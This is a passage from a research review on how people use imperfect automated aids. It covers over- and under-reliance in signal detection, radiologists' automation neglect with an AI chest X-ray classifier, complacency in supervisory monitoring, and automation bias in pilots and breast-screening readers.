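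Bartlett and McCarley's data did not clearly favour either model. They scored each model with a statistic that rewards a close fit and penalises complexity, with lower scores being better. By the usual rule of thumb, a difference of 3 to 7 points is considerable evidence, but the small-shift model scored 2375 and the best version of random deference scored 2374. They still leaned towards small shifts, because random deference could fit the data only if people's deference rates were spread evenly from 0% to 100%, with no typical rate, whereas under the small-shift model nearly everyone had the same fault.

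In *Identifying inefficient strategies in automation-aided signal detection*, Tikhomirov, Bartlett and colleagues (2023) tried to distinguish small criterion shifts from random deference by changing the difficulty of the task. Participants saw numerical readings and judged whether each came from a signal or from noise. For one group, the typical signal and noise readings were further apart, which made the task easier. The researchers fitted a model of each strategy and a third model in which the operator picks one of the two at random on each trial. The third model fitted best. It seems that people waste an aid's information in more than one way, so only persuading them to shift their criterion further would not address the random deference.

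Even without an aid, people in signal detection tasks generally adjust their criterion too little when signals become more common or the payoffs change, a tendency researchers call "sluggish beta". An aid's answer also changes the probability of a signal, so people would be expected to adjust too little to it as well. However, people seem to combine their judgments better with each other than with a machine. McCarley (2020), in *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, reported that teams of a person and an aid with a d' of 3 were substantially less efficient than pairs of human collaborators. But two people can discuss their disagreements, so this comparison doesn't show that distrust of machines is the cause.

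### How one habit can produce both errors

*Leaving money on the table* suggests another mechanism, in which operators don't increase their dependence on the aid enough when it improves or the task gets harder. In an extreme case, an operator with a d' of 2 would always keep the two cutoffs 1.14 apart, as in the fits above, however accurate the aid is. In this example, half the items are signals, both kinds of mistake are equally bad, and the operator and the aid err independently.

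| Aid's accuracy | Best distance between cutoffs | Mistakes per 1,000: aid alone | With the best distance | With a fixed distance of 1.14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 400 | 154 | 168 |
| 85% | 1.73 | 150 | 93 | 100 |
| 93% | 2.64 | 67 | 51 | 77 |
| 96% | 3.18 | 40 | 34 | 69 |

With the 96% aid, the operator's cutoffs are about a third as far apart as they should be. The operator under-relies on the aid and makes 69 mistakes, but always following it would have produced only 40. With the 60% aid, the operator's attitude to machines is the same, but the cutoffs are nearly three times as far apart as they should be. The operator now over-relies on the aid and makes 168 mistakes, compared with 159 when working alone.

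The habit also explains why difficulty matters, because keeping the cutoffs a fixed distance apart causes more avoidable mistakes when the images are harder. The best distance is inversely proportional to the operator's own d', so an operator whose d' falls from 2 to 1 should move the cutoffs twice as far apart. With the 93% aid, that operator should follow the aid almost every time and would then make about 67 mistakes per 1,000, compared with 168 at a fixed distance of 1.14.

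Real people are surely less rigid than this. The calculation also leaves out random deference, which may partly explain why Bartlett and McCarley's participants made about 100 mistakes per 1,000 with a 93% aid, rather than the 77 in the table. But it shows that under-reliance on good aids and over-reliance on poor ones can have the same cause.

There is less evidence for the second half of that pattern, over-reliance on inaccurate aids. The nearly optimal use of the 60% aid is weaker evidence against it than it may seem, because over-reliance on that aid does little harm. In the table's example, it lowers the pair's d' from a possible 2.04 to 1.92, a loss that an experiment could easily miss, while under-reliance on the 96% aid lowers it from 3.66 to 2.96. More direct support comes from research by Maltz and Shinar and by Wickens and Dixon, which *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect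 Alerting* cites as showing that people may keep depending on an aid whose accuracy has fallen below about 75%, even when they would do better to ignore it.

### The 70% estimate

Wickens and Dixon (2007) compared the results of earlier experiments and estimated that an aid stops helping when its reliability, the share of all its answers that are correct, is below about 70%. Researchers give this figure most often for the point below which people are better off without an aid.

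Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) examined that estimate for the US Federal Aviation Administration in *Separation Management*. They describe Wickens and Dixon's work as an informal meta-analysis of sixteen studies. To be included, a study had to let users see the raw data, compare an imperfect aid with no aid, report enough detail to calculate the aid's reliability, and make sure users knew the aid could err. The 70% figure therefore doesn't apply to people who cannot inspect the raw data or who believe the aid is perfect.

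Rein and colleagues analysed twelve studies more formally and found that more reliable aids brought larger benefits, and that the benefit disappeared at 65% reliability. This agrees well with the earlier figure, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 39% to 72%. When signals and non-signals are equally common, random guessing is right 50% of the time, so the interval includes aids that are less accurate than guessing. Rein and colleagues found no statistically significant relationship between the benefit and the aid's hit rate, false alarm rate or positive predictive value.

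Rein and colleagues' own application shows that a threshold for the share of correct answers means little until someone has decided which easy items to count. The administration wanted to know whether its Conflict Probe was accurate enough to display to more air traffic controllers. This software looks for pairs of aircraft that will come too close to each other, up to 20 minutes ahead. Nearly all pairs are in no danger, and the software correctly stays silent about them. The Conflict Probe's reliability was above the confidence interval when Rein and colleagues counted a large set of these correct silences, and below it when they counted none.

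The accuracy an aid needs to break even should also vary with how good the operator is at the task. An ideal operator would never do worse with an aid than without it, since they could always ignore it, so the break-even point reflects how people weight the aid. For the operator with the fixed distance of 1.14 between cutoffs, an aid starts to do harm when its accuracy falls below about 64%. The corresponding figure is 57% for an operator with a d' of 1 and 70% for one with a d' of 3. These numbers depend on the assumed habit, but it makes sense that a better operator needs a better aid to benefit. A designer would do well to treat 70% as a warning sign and to test the aid with the people who will use it.

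### When the aid and the operator see the same evidence

In the speckled-image experiments, the aid was no more likely to be wrong about an image that misled a participant than about any other. Outside the laboratory, a person and an aid often work from the same information, so they may well make errors on the same cases.

If an operator misjudges 159 of 1,000 items, an aid misjudges 67, and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on roughly 11 items. If they instead tend to fail on the same items, both might be wrong on 50. The value of combining them differs a good deal between the two cases, even though neither one's accuracy has changed.

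| Per 1,000 items | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 785 | 824 |
| Both wrong | 11 | 50 |
| Only the operator wrong | 148 | 109 |
| Only the aid wrong | 56 | 17 |
| Chance that they are wrong when they agree | 1.3% | 5.7% |
| Chance that the aid is right when they disagree | 72% | 87% |

In the second column, an operator and aid that agree are wrong more than four times as often as under independence, so agreement is weaker evidence that their answer is correct. The operator should also be more willing to defer to the aid when they disagree. The operator's own judgment could correct only 17 of the aid's errors, compared with 56 under independence, so even perfect use of both opinions gains less.

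Elvers and Elrif (1997), in *The Effects of Correlation and Response Bias in Alerted Monitor Displays*, confirmed the loss with real people. Their participants worked with an automated alarm to detect abnormal states of a system while doing a tracking task. The information monitored by the person and the alarm overlapped completely, partly or not at all. Their joint sensitivity fell as the overlap grew, and the alarm's benefits did not always outweigh its drawbacks. Elvers and Elrif thought the conditions with more overlap were probably closer to real life.

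It is less clear whether people notice the overlap and allow for it. In an experiment with numerical readings, some participants' observations were correlated with the aid's and others' were not. The contingent criterion model described both groups well, and both used the aid about equally efficiently. This could mean that participants adjusted for the correlation or that they never thought about it.

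Shared errors also make the benchmarks too strict, so people can appear to use an aid less efficiently than they do. This cannot explain away the main finding, though, because the speckled-image aid was designed to err independently. Operators can also match an aid's accuracy by copying it, however strongly their errors are correlated with its errors, so the face-matching participants who did worse than the recognition system could have done as well as it did by copying its answers.

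### How radiologists weigh an AI's reading against their own

Students sorting fictional minerals might not behave as experts do. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, studied 227 professional radiologists, most recruited through companies that read images remotely for US hospitals. The radiologists examined chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients. The main analysis covers two kinds of signal, airspace opacity (a cloudy area in the lungs) and abnormalities of the heart and the central part of the chest.

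The aid was CheXpert, an image classifier from 2019 that its developers had trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. It reported a probability for each condition instead of a yes or no. The radiologists also gave probabilities, and recommended whether to treat or follow up. They worked with or without the AI's prediction, and with or without the patient's clinical history, which CheXpert never used. Before starting, they read about the AI's accuracy, looked at fifty example images with its output, and had to pass a comprehension test.

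The correct reading of a chest X-ray can rarely be confirmed with certainty, so Agarwal and colleagues averaged the probabilities from five experienced chest specialists, who had both the image and the history. They counted a condition as present if the average was above 50%. "Accuracy" in this experiment therefore means agreement with that panel. The results held when the researchers defined the standard in several other ways.

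The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Its area under the curve was 0.85, meaning that a randomly chosen case with the condition had an 85% chance of getting a higher probability than a randomly chosen case without it. Assuming normal curves of equal width, that corresponds to a d' of about 1.5. The best statistical combination of a radiologist's reading and the AI's would have scored 0.88, or a d' of about 1.7. Combining the two could therefore have improved accuracy, but by much less than in the speckled-image task, where the aid was far better than the participants and made its errors independently.

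Seeing the AI's prediction did not make the radiologists more accurate on average, although it brought their own probabilities 18% closer to the AI's. It also slowed them by about 4%. The clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average distance from the panel's answer by 4%.

The average combines helpful and harmful effects. The AI's prediction helped when it confidently ruled out a condition and did harm when it was in the uncertain middle range. It also helped radiologists who had been unsure and hurt those who had been highly confident that a condition was absent.

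To find out why, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much weight the radiologists gave to each source. They used the two versions of the experiment, with 68 radiologists between them, in which the same person read the same case both with and without the AI. In one version at least two weeks separated the repeated readings, so that radiologists would be unlikely to remember what the AI had predicted. The model is a weighted form of Bayes' theorem:

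log(final odds) = b × log(AI's likelihood ratio) + d × log(odds from the radiologist's own reading)

The d here is a weight, unrelated to d'. The AI's likelihood ratio is how many times more probable its output is if the condition is present than if it is absent. A rational reader would set both weights to 1. The radiologists' estimated weights were 0.88 for their own reading and 0.26 for the AI, a pattern that Agarwal and colleagues call *automation neglect*.

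With a weight of 0.26, AI output that should multiply the odds of disease by 10 multiplies them by only 1.8. Suppose a radiologist puts the probability of an opacity at 30%, and the AI's output favours an opacity by 10 to 1. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, the probability should rise to 81%. A radiologist with the estimated weights would report 46%, and might still conclude that there is probably no opacity.

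Underweighting cannot be the whole explanation. If it were, the AI should have helped a little everywhere, because a reader who moves too little in the right direction still ends up closer to the truth. Agarwal and colleagues found that a second mistake fitted the data much better. The radiologists treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray.

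This mistake can lead a reader to adjust their estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose that 15% of patients have an opacity, and the AI reports a probability of 30%. Someone who hasn't seen the image should become more concerned, because 30% is double the usual rate. But a radiologist who has noticed a suspicious shadow might expect the AI to give a much higher number, so for them 30% could be a reason for less concern. The radiologists in the experiment behaved like someone who hasn't seen the image. When the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, they raised their probabilities on average, whereas a rational reader would have lowered them.

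Agarwal and colleagues estimate that treating the AI as independent evidence pointed radiologists in the wrong direction in 22.5% of readings. In those cases, the AI increased their average distance from the panel's answer by 0.042 on a scale from 0 to 1. In another 25.1%, treating the AI as independent pointed them in the right direction without overstating the evidence, and the AI reduced the distance by 0.095. In the remaining 52.4%, it pointed them in the right direction but overstated the evidence, and the distance grew by 0.032. Weighted by frequency, the gains and losses nearly cancel.

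So the same radiologist can give the AI too little weight overall and still count some of its evidence twice. Telling radiologists to trust the AI more would address the first mistake but could make the second worse.

The weights describe the group, and individual radiologists varied widely around them. About 48% of the radiologists did better with the AI. Paying for accuracy made no significant difference. The experiment gave the radiologists little chance to learn from their mistakes, and Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether training or longer experience would correct the weights.

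The researchers then calculated who should read each case, given how radiologists actually weigh the AI's prediction against their own reading and what their time costs. They found that the AI should decide alone when it is confident, and that most other cases should go to a radiologist who does not see its prediction. Even if missing an opacity were extremely costly, a radiologist would take part in only 51% of cases, usually without seeing the AI's prediction. If radiologists combined the two sources correctly, many more cases would go to a radiologist who sees the prediction.

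## Complacency: missed failures when attention is divided

The participants in the last section's experiments could give every item their full attention, but pilots and control-room staff usually can't, because they supervise automation while doing other work. They tend to make the opposite mistake with a good system, not checking it often or carefully enough to catch its failures.

Aviation investigators were calling missed failures of this kind complacency before anyone had produced them in a laboratory. A NASA definition describes complacency as "self-satisfaction which may result in non-vigilance", which is hard to use because nobody can observe self-satisfaction. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews the experiments and offers a working definition that replaces the state of mind with three conditions: a person is monitoring an automated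 system, monitors it less than some standard requires, and performs visibly worse as a result. Usually the person misses a failure, but a very late response also counts. Most disputes about complacency concern the second condition, because someone has to set the standard.

### The flight simulation

Parasuraman and colleagues measured the effect in 1993 with 40 people and a simplified cockpit on a personal computer. Participants manually kept an aircraft inside a rectangle with a joystick and ran pumps to keep two fuel tanks at the right level. Another window showed four engine gauges. Now and then a gauge moved to an abnormal value, and software normally reset it. The signal was an engine fault that the software failed to correct. Participants had ten seconds to respond before the gauge reset itself and the event counted as a miss. Nobody told them about their misses.

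Reliability here means the share of engine faults that the software corrected, whereas in the 70% estimate discussed earlier it meant the share of all answers from an aid that were correct. Each ten-minute block contained 16 faults. For some participants, reliability stayed at 87.5%, which left them two faults per block to catch. For others, it stayed at 56.25%, which left them seven. For the rest, it switched between the two levels every ten minutes. Everyone worked for four half-hour sessions.

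Participants caught 33% of the automation's failures when its reliability was constant and 82% when its reliability kept changing. The gap appeared after about 20 minutes. Participants who had only the gauges to watch caught nearly all the failures.

Each fault lasts ten seconds, so someone who glances at the gauges every 30 seconds and recognises every fault they look at would catch a third of the faults. To catch 82%, they would have to glance about every 12 seconds.

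The detection rates cover only faults the software failed to correct. The table combines these rates with the software's corrections, on the assumption that the 33% detection rate applies to both constant levels, which did not differ significantly.

| Software, per 1,000 engine faults | Left for the operator | Caught by neither |
|---|---|---|
| Constant 87.5% | 125 | 84 |
| Constant 56.25% | 438 | 293 |
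| Alternating (72% on average) | 281 | 51 |

The alternating software was worse than the steady 87.5% software, but its operators paid more attention, so fewer faults went uncorrected. This is a poor reason to make good software worse, because steady software that corrected 95% of faults would leave only 50 uncorrected even if its operator caught none. In an experiment with alarms of four reliability levels between 69% and 94%, all of which tended to miss faults, every group with an alarm monitored better than people without one. People with the most reliable alarm performed best, while those with the least reliable one had to work harder to benefit from it and did worse on another task.

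### Rarer failures, better automation and more experienced operators

Two failures every ten minutes is far more than a working pilot would see. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) therefore let the automation fail only once in a 30-minute session. Many participants who had other tasks missed the failure, and more missed it when it came late in the session.

Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, also had people fly a simulated aircraft by hand while monitoring an automated display. Reliability close to that of real equipment severely impaired their monitoring, and they became less likely to detect a single failure as they gained experience with the system.

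People are no better at catching failures when automation is nearly perfect. Foroughi, Devlin and colleagues (2021), in *Near-Perfect Automation*, asked 73 people to supervise three automated search feeds for 40 minutes. The automation made two mistakes in that time, one miss and one false alarm. Only 34% of participants identified the miss, which came with no alert to prompt them, while 67% identified the false alarm.

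It is less clear whether complacency grows steadily with reliability. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (2019), which presents a questionnaire on people's proneness to complacency, cites an experiment in which participants detected more failures when reliability was lower, though still fewer than people who had no automation. But in *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019), 96 participants watched three displays at once, with reliabilities of 70%, 85% and 95%, and detected failures about equally well on all three. They did worse when their workload was heavier. People may form a single opinion of a whole system and watch all its parts accordingly. If so, designers cannot count on operators to watch the least reliable component more closely.

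The first failure is a special case because the operator has only seen the automation work until then. It can serve as a warning only if the operator notices it. Foroughi and colleagues found that trust fell among participants who detected the failures and rose among those who did not. A person who misses the first failure may therefore be less likely to catch the next one.

Experienced operators are also prone to complacency, including pilots who worked with the flight simulation. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) tested experienced air traffic controllers with an aid that warned of aircraft on conflicting paths. When the aid missed a conflict, controllers were less likely to notice it than when they worked without the aid. Parasuraman and Manzey conclude from the wider literature that complacency affects novices and experts alike, and that simple practice cannot overcome it. This may be because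 practice mostly consists of watching the automation work correctly. Returning the task to operators at intervals works better than simple practice.

Moving the gauges to the centre of the screen did not prevent complacency in an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1997). They tested whether participants missed faults only because the gauges sat at the edge of the screen, away from the tasks that kept them busy. Twelve people used automation whose reliability was either constant at 87.5% or alternating, and those whose automation had constant reliability still monitored it poorly.

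### Looking at the gauges and seeing the fault

People can miss a fault because they didn't look or because they looked without noticing it, and researchers cannot tell which from detection rates alone. Parasuraman and colleagues had only informal video observations of where their participants looked, which showed no clear difference between the groups. A later replication with 24 people used an eye tracker that recorded gaze 30 times a second.

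The participants whose automation had a constant reliability of 87.5% again caught the fewest failures. They also went longest between looks at the gauges. Across all participants, longer gaps between looks were correlated with lower detection (r = −0.57). So far, these results fit the definition of complacency.

The time between these participants' looks at the gauges grew for the first 30 minutes and then shrank. By the eighth ten-minute block, they were checking the gauges about as often as everyone else, but their detection rate stayed lower.

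Divided attention could explain this. A person who is working out which fuel pump to switch on may look at a gauge without taking in its reading. Vision researchers call this a looked-but-failed-to-see error. Wee, Song and Wolfe (2026) note in *Driver gaze behaviour when monitoring for road hazards* that such errors become more common in visual search when people divide their attention. The timing of looks could also explain the missed faults, because an average interval can hide long gaps. Someone who looks five times in quick succession and then not at all for a minute will miss most ten-second faults that occur in that minute. An eye-tracking study would have to report when each look fell relative to each fault to tell these explanations apart.

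Other eye-movement results also show that monitoring depends on more than the share of time spent on each display. The 96 participants with three displays divided their gaze almost equally among them but still overlooked the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms. In the near-perfect system, participants who caught the failures looked at the central feed longer and returned to it more often than those who did not. Those who caught the false alarm also scanned in a more complex pattern around the time it occurred. But a varied gaze is not always a good sign. In recent data from a flight simulation of the same type, people with more trust in the automation's performance moved their eyes more randomly.

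Trust seems to affect where people look. In *Investigating shifts in driver attention and trust* (2025), drivers with higher trust looked longer and more often at displays inside the vehicle when automation was driving or handing back control, and they looked at a tablet sooner. In the flight-simulation replication, people with higher trust tended to wait longer between looks (a correlation of 0.34) and to detect fewer failures (−0.39). However, average trust was about the same at every level of reliability. The people whose automation was constantly 87.5% reliable were worst at detecting failures, but they did not report trusting it more than others did, and they had the least confidence in their own monitoring. These results don't fit well with the idea that operators were self-satisfied, although with six people in each group the experiment could easily have missed a difference in trust.

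### Long watches and rare targets

People also miss signals for reasons unrelated to trust in a machine. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock-like pointer for occasional double jumps, and their detection rate dropped within the first half-hour. Researchers call this decline the *vigilance decrement*. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (2017) attributes failures of vigilance to people's inability to sustain attention for hours, whereas complacency arises when people overestimate a system's competence and put less effort into watching it.

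Complacency and the vigilance decrement can look alike in the data, since both lead to more misses as a session goes on. Two results from the flight simulation help separate them. People whose automation had constant reliability caught 33% of failures, while those whose automation alternated in reliability caught 82%. Both groups sat at the screen for equally long, so time on watch alone cannot explain the difference. People who only watched the gauges did very well, although one would expect a vigilance decrement during an uneventful watch with nothing else to do. Molloy and Parasuraman's single-failure result is harder to classify. Their participants were more likely to miss the failure when it came late, which could reflect growing trust, fading attention or both.

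*Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* (2026) uses eye movements to distinguish people who have mentally withdrawn from a supervisory task from people whose vigilance has dropped. If these signs hold up elsewhere, an experimenter could tell which of the two preceded a particular miss. Mind wandering seems a less promising explanation for the effect of reliability, because in *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* (2018) it did not depend on how reliable the automation was.

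The other rival explanation is that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people search cluttered images for tools, with no automation and no second task. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. Much of this effect is a shift in the criterion, and the formulas in the second section show why such a shift can be rational. If misses and false alarms are equally bad, an ideal observer with a d' of 2 catches 84% of signals when half the items contain one, but only about 10% when 1% do. Highly reliable automation rarely fails, so some of what looks like complacency may be this ordinary response to rare targets.

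The replication tested that possibility by comparing blocks with the same number of failures. In blocks where the software was 87.5% reliable, both groups had two failures to find, but people with alternating automation found significantly more than people with constant automation, so the rarity of failures within the block did not cause the difference. However, the alternating group had just come from a block with seven failures or was about to enter one. Over the whole experiment it encountered 54 failures, compared with 24 for the constant group, so it may have learned to expect more.

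The group whose automation stayed 56.25% reliable provides a better test of whether people missed failures because failures were rare, since it met 84 of them. If rarity explained the misses, this group should have detected the largest share. In the original experiment, it did about as badly as the group with 87.5% reliability, which is strong evidence against rarity. But in the replication it did about as well as the group with alternating reliability, so that result doesn't count strongly against rarity. The replicators suspected that some undocumented detail of the procedure had differed. Until someone resolves the conflict, it is safer to conclude that rarity cannot explain all of the effect, though it may explain some.

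In *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000), Farrell and Lewandowsky simulated an operator with a network of simple connected units that learns from repeated experience. The network reproduced the drop in monitoring under automation, as well as the effects of varying reliability and task complexity. Because the network has no attitude towards machines, this result suggests that ordinary learning is enough to produce complacent behaviour, though it doesn't show that people learn in the same way.

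### Moray's objection: rare checking may be rational

Neville Moray, who studied how operators divide their attention among instruments, objected that missed failures do not prove complacency. Nobody can look everywhere at once, so even an operator who divides attention perfectly will miss some signals. He argued that complacency means checking less often than the best rate. He called operators who check more often than that sceptical, and those who check at the best rate *eutectic*. An experimenter cannot tell whether a participant is complacent, sceptical or eutectic without calculating the best rate.

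In the flight simulation, suppose that failures arrive at random and that each glance at the gauges slightly worsens the operator's performance on the other tasks. An operator who glances every ten seconds makes 60 glances per block and catches every failure. With the 87.5% software, the operator finds two failures, or one per 30 glances. With the 56.25% software, the operator finds seven, or about one per nine glances. Checking is therefore worthwhile only if a missed failure does more harm than 30 glances in the first case, or about nine in the second.

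If missing a failure is as bad as having to make 20 glances, the operator should check the worse software every ten seconds and never check the better one. Checking half as often would not improve on either choice, because it halves both the glances and the failures caught. An operator who follows this policy misses every failure of the better software without having made a mistake. Failures of real equipment can be far rarer. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* mentions systems that fail once every 10 million hours. If each failure were visible for ten seconds, finding one would take about 3.6 billion glances, though checking might still be worthwhile if the failure could bring down an airliner.

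One reply is that participants seem to have gained nothing from checking less. If those with constant 87.5% automation had sensibly moved their attention to more valuable work, they should have done that work better. In the replication, their tracking and fuel management were no better than anyone else's. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman also found no sign of a trade-off between tasks. These small experiments might have missed a modest gain, but those who think there was one now need to provide evidence for it.

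The replication also estimated how often people should look at each window. Participants looked at each window at fixed intervals, paced by a metronome, to measure how much their performance suffered as the intervals lengthened. With the three tasks weighted equally, the resulting model put the optimum at one look every 1.5 seconds for the tracking window, every 4.3 seconds for the gauges and every 8.5 seconds for the fuel display. By this standard, people with constant 87.5% automation checked the gauges too little, while those with alternating automation did not differ significantly from the optimum.

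The researchers declined to call this complacency, although it looks like it, because these participants moved towards the optimum over time. They reasoned that complacency should get worse as people get used to reliable automation. This adds a requirement that isn't in the three-part definition. Someone who checks too rarely for the first hour and misses faults as a result meets that definition, whatever happens afterwards.

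The model has a more serious problem. It recommends almost the same rate of checking for both levels of reliability because it scores the percentage of failures missed, so it penalizes missing two out of two failures as heavily as missing seven out of seven. If it had counted the number of missed failures, as in the example of the glances, it would have recommended checking the more reliable software less often. The participants knew only that the three tasks were equally important, which does not show which way of scoring is right. So the experiment cannot settle Moray's question, even with good eye-tracking data.

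A study to settle whether operators check too rarely would first have to set a penalty for each error, such as a fixed number of points for every missed fault and for every second that the aircraft is outside the rectangle. Because the experimenters would also know how often failures occur and how long they stay visible, they could compute the best rate of checking for each operator. They would need to record every look and ask participants how often they expect the automation to fail. An operator who checks at the right rate for one failure per hour, when the true rate is ten, needs better information but perhaps not more diligence. Finally, the study would have to test whether participants took in what they looked at, because Moray's argument concerns how often people should look and can't be used to defend someone who looks at an abnormal gauge and doesn't notice it.

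Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) came closer to such a standard with a different task, in which an aid diagnosed faults in a simulated plant. For each diagnosis, they identified the readings an operator would have to inspect to verify it, then counted how many the operator did inspect. An experimenter can use this count to determine whether someone fully checked a particular diagnosis, but not whether a full check was worth the time.

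### Dekker's objection: the word explains nothing

Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, object to the concept of complacency because they regard it as a folk label that seems to explain an accident but only renames it. For example, an investigator may say that a crew missed a warning because it was complacent, when the only evidence of complacency is the missed warning. No observation could refute such an explanation. The aviation consultancy Aerossurance raises a similar doubt about safety investigations in its commentary *Complacency*, quoting Moray and Inagaki, who wrote that calling behaviour complacent is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals".

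The label "complacency" can easily mislead, as an incident at Lisbon's air traffic control centre shows. For 21 minutes the radar display showed an airliner in the wrong place because the new antennas' software was incompatible with the main system. The controller noticed something was wrong. He had the pilot identify the aircraft again, asked for its heading and found that it differed from the radar's. He then looked up its transponder code on the flight strips and telephoned the flight data section to confirm it. The identity checks all matched, so he trusted the radar again. When the pilot reported a collision warning and asked to descend, the controller saw no conflict but approved the descent, which put the aircraft in the path of another one. The display had shown the true position for only two seconds. Afterwards, three incident experts needed 18 minutes of discussion to work out what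 he should have done.

A published account of the incident discusses it as overtrust in automation. Under the three-part definition, however, it is not complacency, because the controller checked the system repeatedly and the checks available to him could not readily expose the fault. The best answer to Dekker and Hollnagel is that Parasuraman and Manzey's definition can exclude a case like this, which a synonym for "missed it" could not do. But the definition can exclude a case only when there is evidence of how the operator monitored the system. Experimenters can collect that evidence with an eye tracker, but an accident investigator who has only the outcome cannot tell a complacent crew from one that checked sensibly and was unlucky.

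## Automation bias: acting on an aid's wrong advice

In most of the failures in the last section, the automation missed a fault and so did the person watching it. An aid can also recommend the wrong action, as when a cockpit display reports an engine fire that isn't there and the crew shuts down a healthy engine. Mosier and Skitka (1996) used the term *automation bias* for both problems and defined it as the use of automated cues as a shortcut that replaces careful seeking and processing of information.

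The bias leads to two kinds of error. In an *omission error*, the operator fails to respond to a problem because the aid did not signal it. In a *commission error*, the operator acts on a wrong cue without checking the raw data, or despite raw data that contradict it. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, connect these errors to Meyer's terms: undue reliance, in the narrow sense, produces omission errors, and undue compliance produces commission errors.

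Automation bias overlaps with complacency but is not the same thing. Suppose a fuel gauge enters its red zone, the aid gives no warning, and the pilot misses it because he hasn't looked at the gauge for two minutes. If he should have looked sooner, this is both an omission error and complacency. Now suppose the aid wrongly announces that the gauge is in the red, and the pilot looks at it, sees a normal reading and presses the reset button anyway. This is a commission error without complacency, because he checked the gauge promptly and read it correctly. If he had pressed the button without looking, it would have been both a commission error and complacency.

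### Pilots and students in simulated flights

Mosier, Skitka and two colleagues (1998) measured both kinds of error in airline pilots flying a simulator. The pilots missed about 55% of the problems that the automation did not announce. Every pilot who received a false engine-fire message shut the engine down, although the other instruments showed no fire. The experiment had no comparison group flying without the automation, so it could not show how many of the unannounced problems pilots would have missed anyway.

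In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka describes an experiment that made the missing comparison. Eighty students used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. The signals were 100 events that required a button press, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half the students had an aid that announced events and recommended a response. It failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction on six others. The researchers had told these students that the aid could fail but that the gauges and map were always right.

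| Events | Correct with the aid | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid announced correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that the aid did not announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 with a wrong instruction | 2.1 | about 6.0 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The unaided figure for events with a wrong instruction can be calculated from the other totals. Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it did not announce, compared with 3% for students without it, and they followed 65% of its wrong instructions. They could have avoided each of these errors by checking the right gauge.

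Even so, the aid did more good than harm. Compared with participants who had no aid, those who had it got about 11 more events right where the aid was correct and about 6 fewer where it failed. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, say in summary that participants without automation outperformed those with it, but that is true only for the 12 events on which the aid failed, not for all 100.

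The students underestimated the aid, thinking it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%, so overestimating it does not explain why they followed it. Errors of both kinds were more common among students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map. The students with the aid also don't seem to have used the attention they saved, since they followed the moving target no better than those without it.

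### How a missing mark becomes evidence

Some of the best-known evidence on omission errors comes from breast screening. Readers examine mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) for cancer, which is the signal, and decide whether to recall each woman for further tests. Computer-aided detection marks areas that might be cancerous so that readers do not overlook them. The designers meant these marks only to add to what readers found, and the prescribed procedure did not allow readers to cancel a recall just because the aid had marked nothing.

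In a 2004 experiment, Alberdi and three colleagues showed 60 sets of mammograms to 20 readers with an aid's output and 19 without it. Half the sets contained a cancer, and the researchers chose the sets so that the aid's output was wrong for half of the cancers. Readers with the aid found fewer cancers than those without it, and the difference was greatest for the cancers on which the aid had failed. Aids fail much less often in a clinic, so the result shows that they can cause this harm but not how much they cause in practice.

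Alberdi and colleagues report that such effects could occur even among readers who said they mistrusted the aid, and argue that some of them follow from sound reasoning rather than carelessness. When an aid marks most cancers, the absence of a mark is some evidence that no cancer is present.

If 100 of 1,000 vaguely suspicious spots are cancer, and an aid marks 90 of the cancers and 270 of the 900 harmless spots, then 10 of the 640 unmarked spots are cancer. The absence of a mark therefore lowers the chance of cancer from 10% to 1.6%. A reader who orders a recall whenever the chance exceeds 5% would order one for every spot without the aid, but would pass the unmarked ones with it. The reader would then miss 10 cancers that they would have caught alone, and spare 630 harmless spots from a recall. A better aid gives the reader more reason to pass unmarked spots. If it marked 99 of the 100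 cancers, the chance of cancer in an unmarked spot would be only 0.16%.

Alberdi and colleagues call this *normative reliance*, because a rational decision-maker would do the same. They also describe a second cause of the same misses. The marks prompt some extra recalls, and a screening service can handle only a limited number, so readers may start to demand stronger evidence before recalling a woman for an unmarked spot. In both cases the reader sees the spot but has changed the criterion for judging it.

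Readers can also search less. They may stop once they have examined the marked areas, or run out of time explaining false marks. Only some of this would count as complacency, and the remedy depends on the cause. For example, requiring readers to record a decision before they see the marks might protect their search, but the extra step could add to the time pressure.

The harm was greatest among the strongest readers. Povyakalo and colleagues (2013), cited in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026), compared the same readers with and without an aid. The aid raised the hit rate of the less discriminating readers by 1.6 percentage points and lowered that of the six most discriminating by 14.5 points. The gain was on relatively easy cancers and the loss on difficult ones. A likely reason is that only the best readers could find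 the difficult cancers unaided, so only they had many such detections to lose.

### Training people to expect failures

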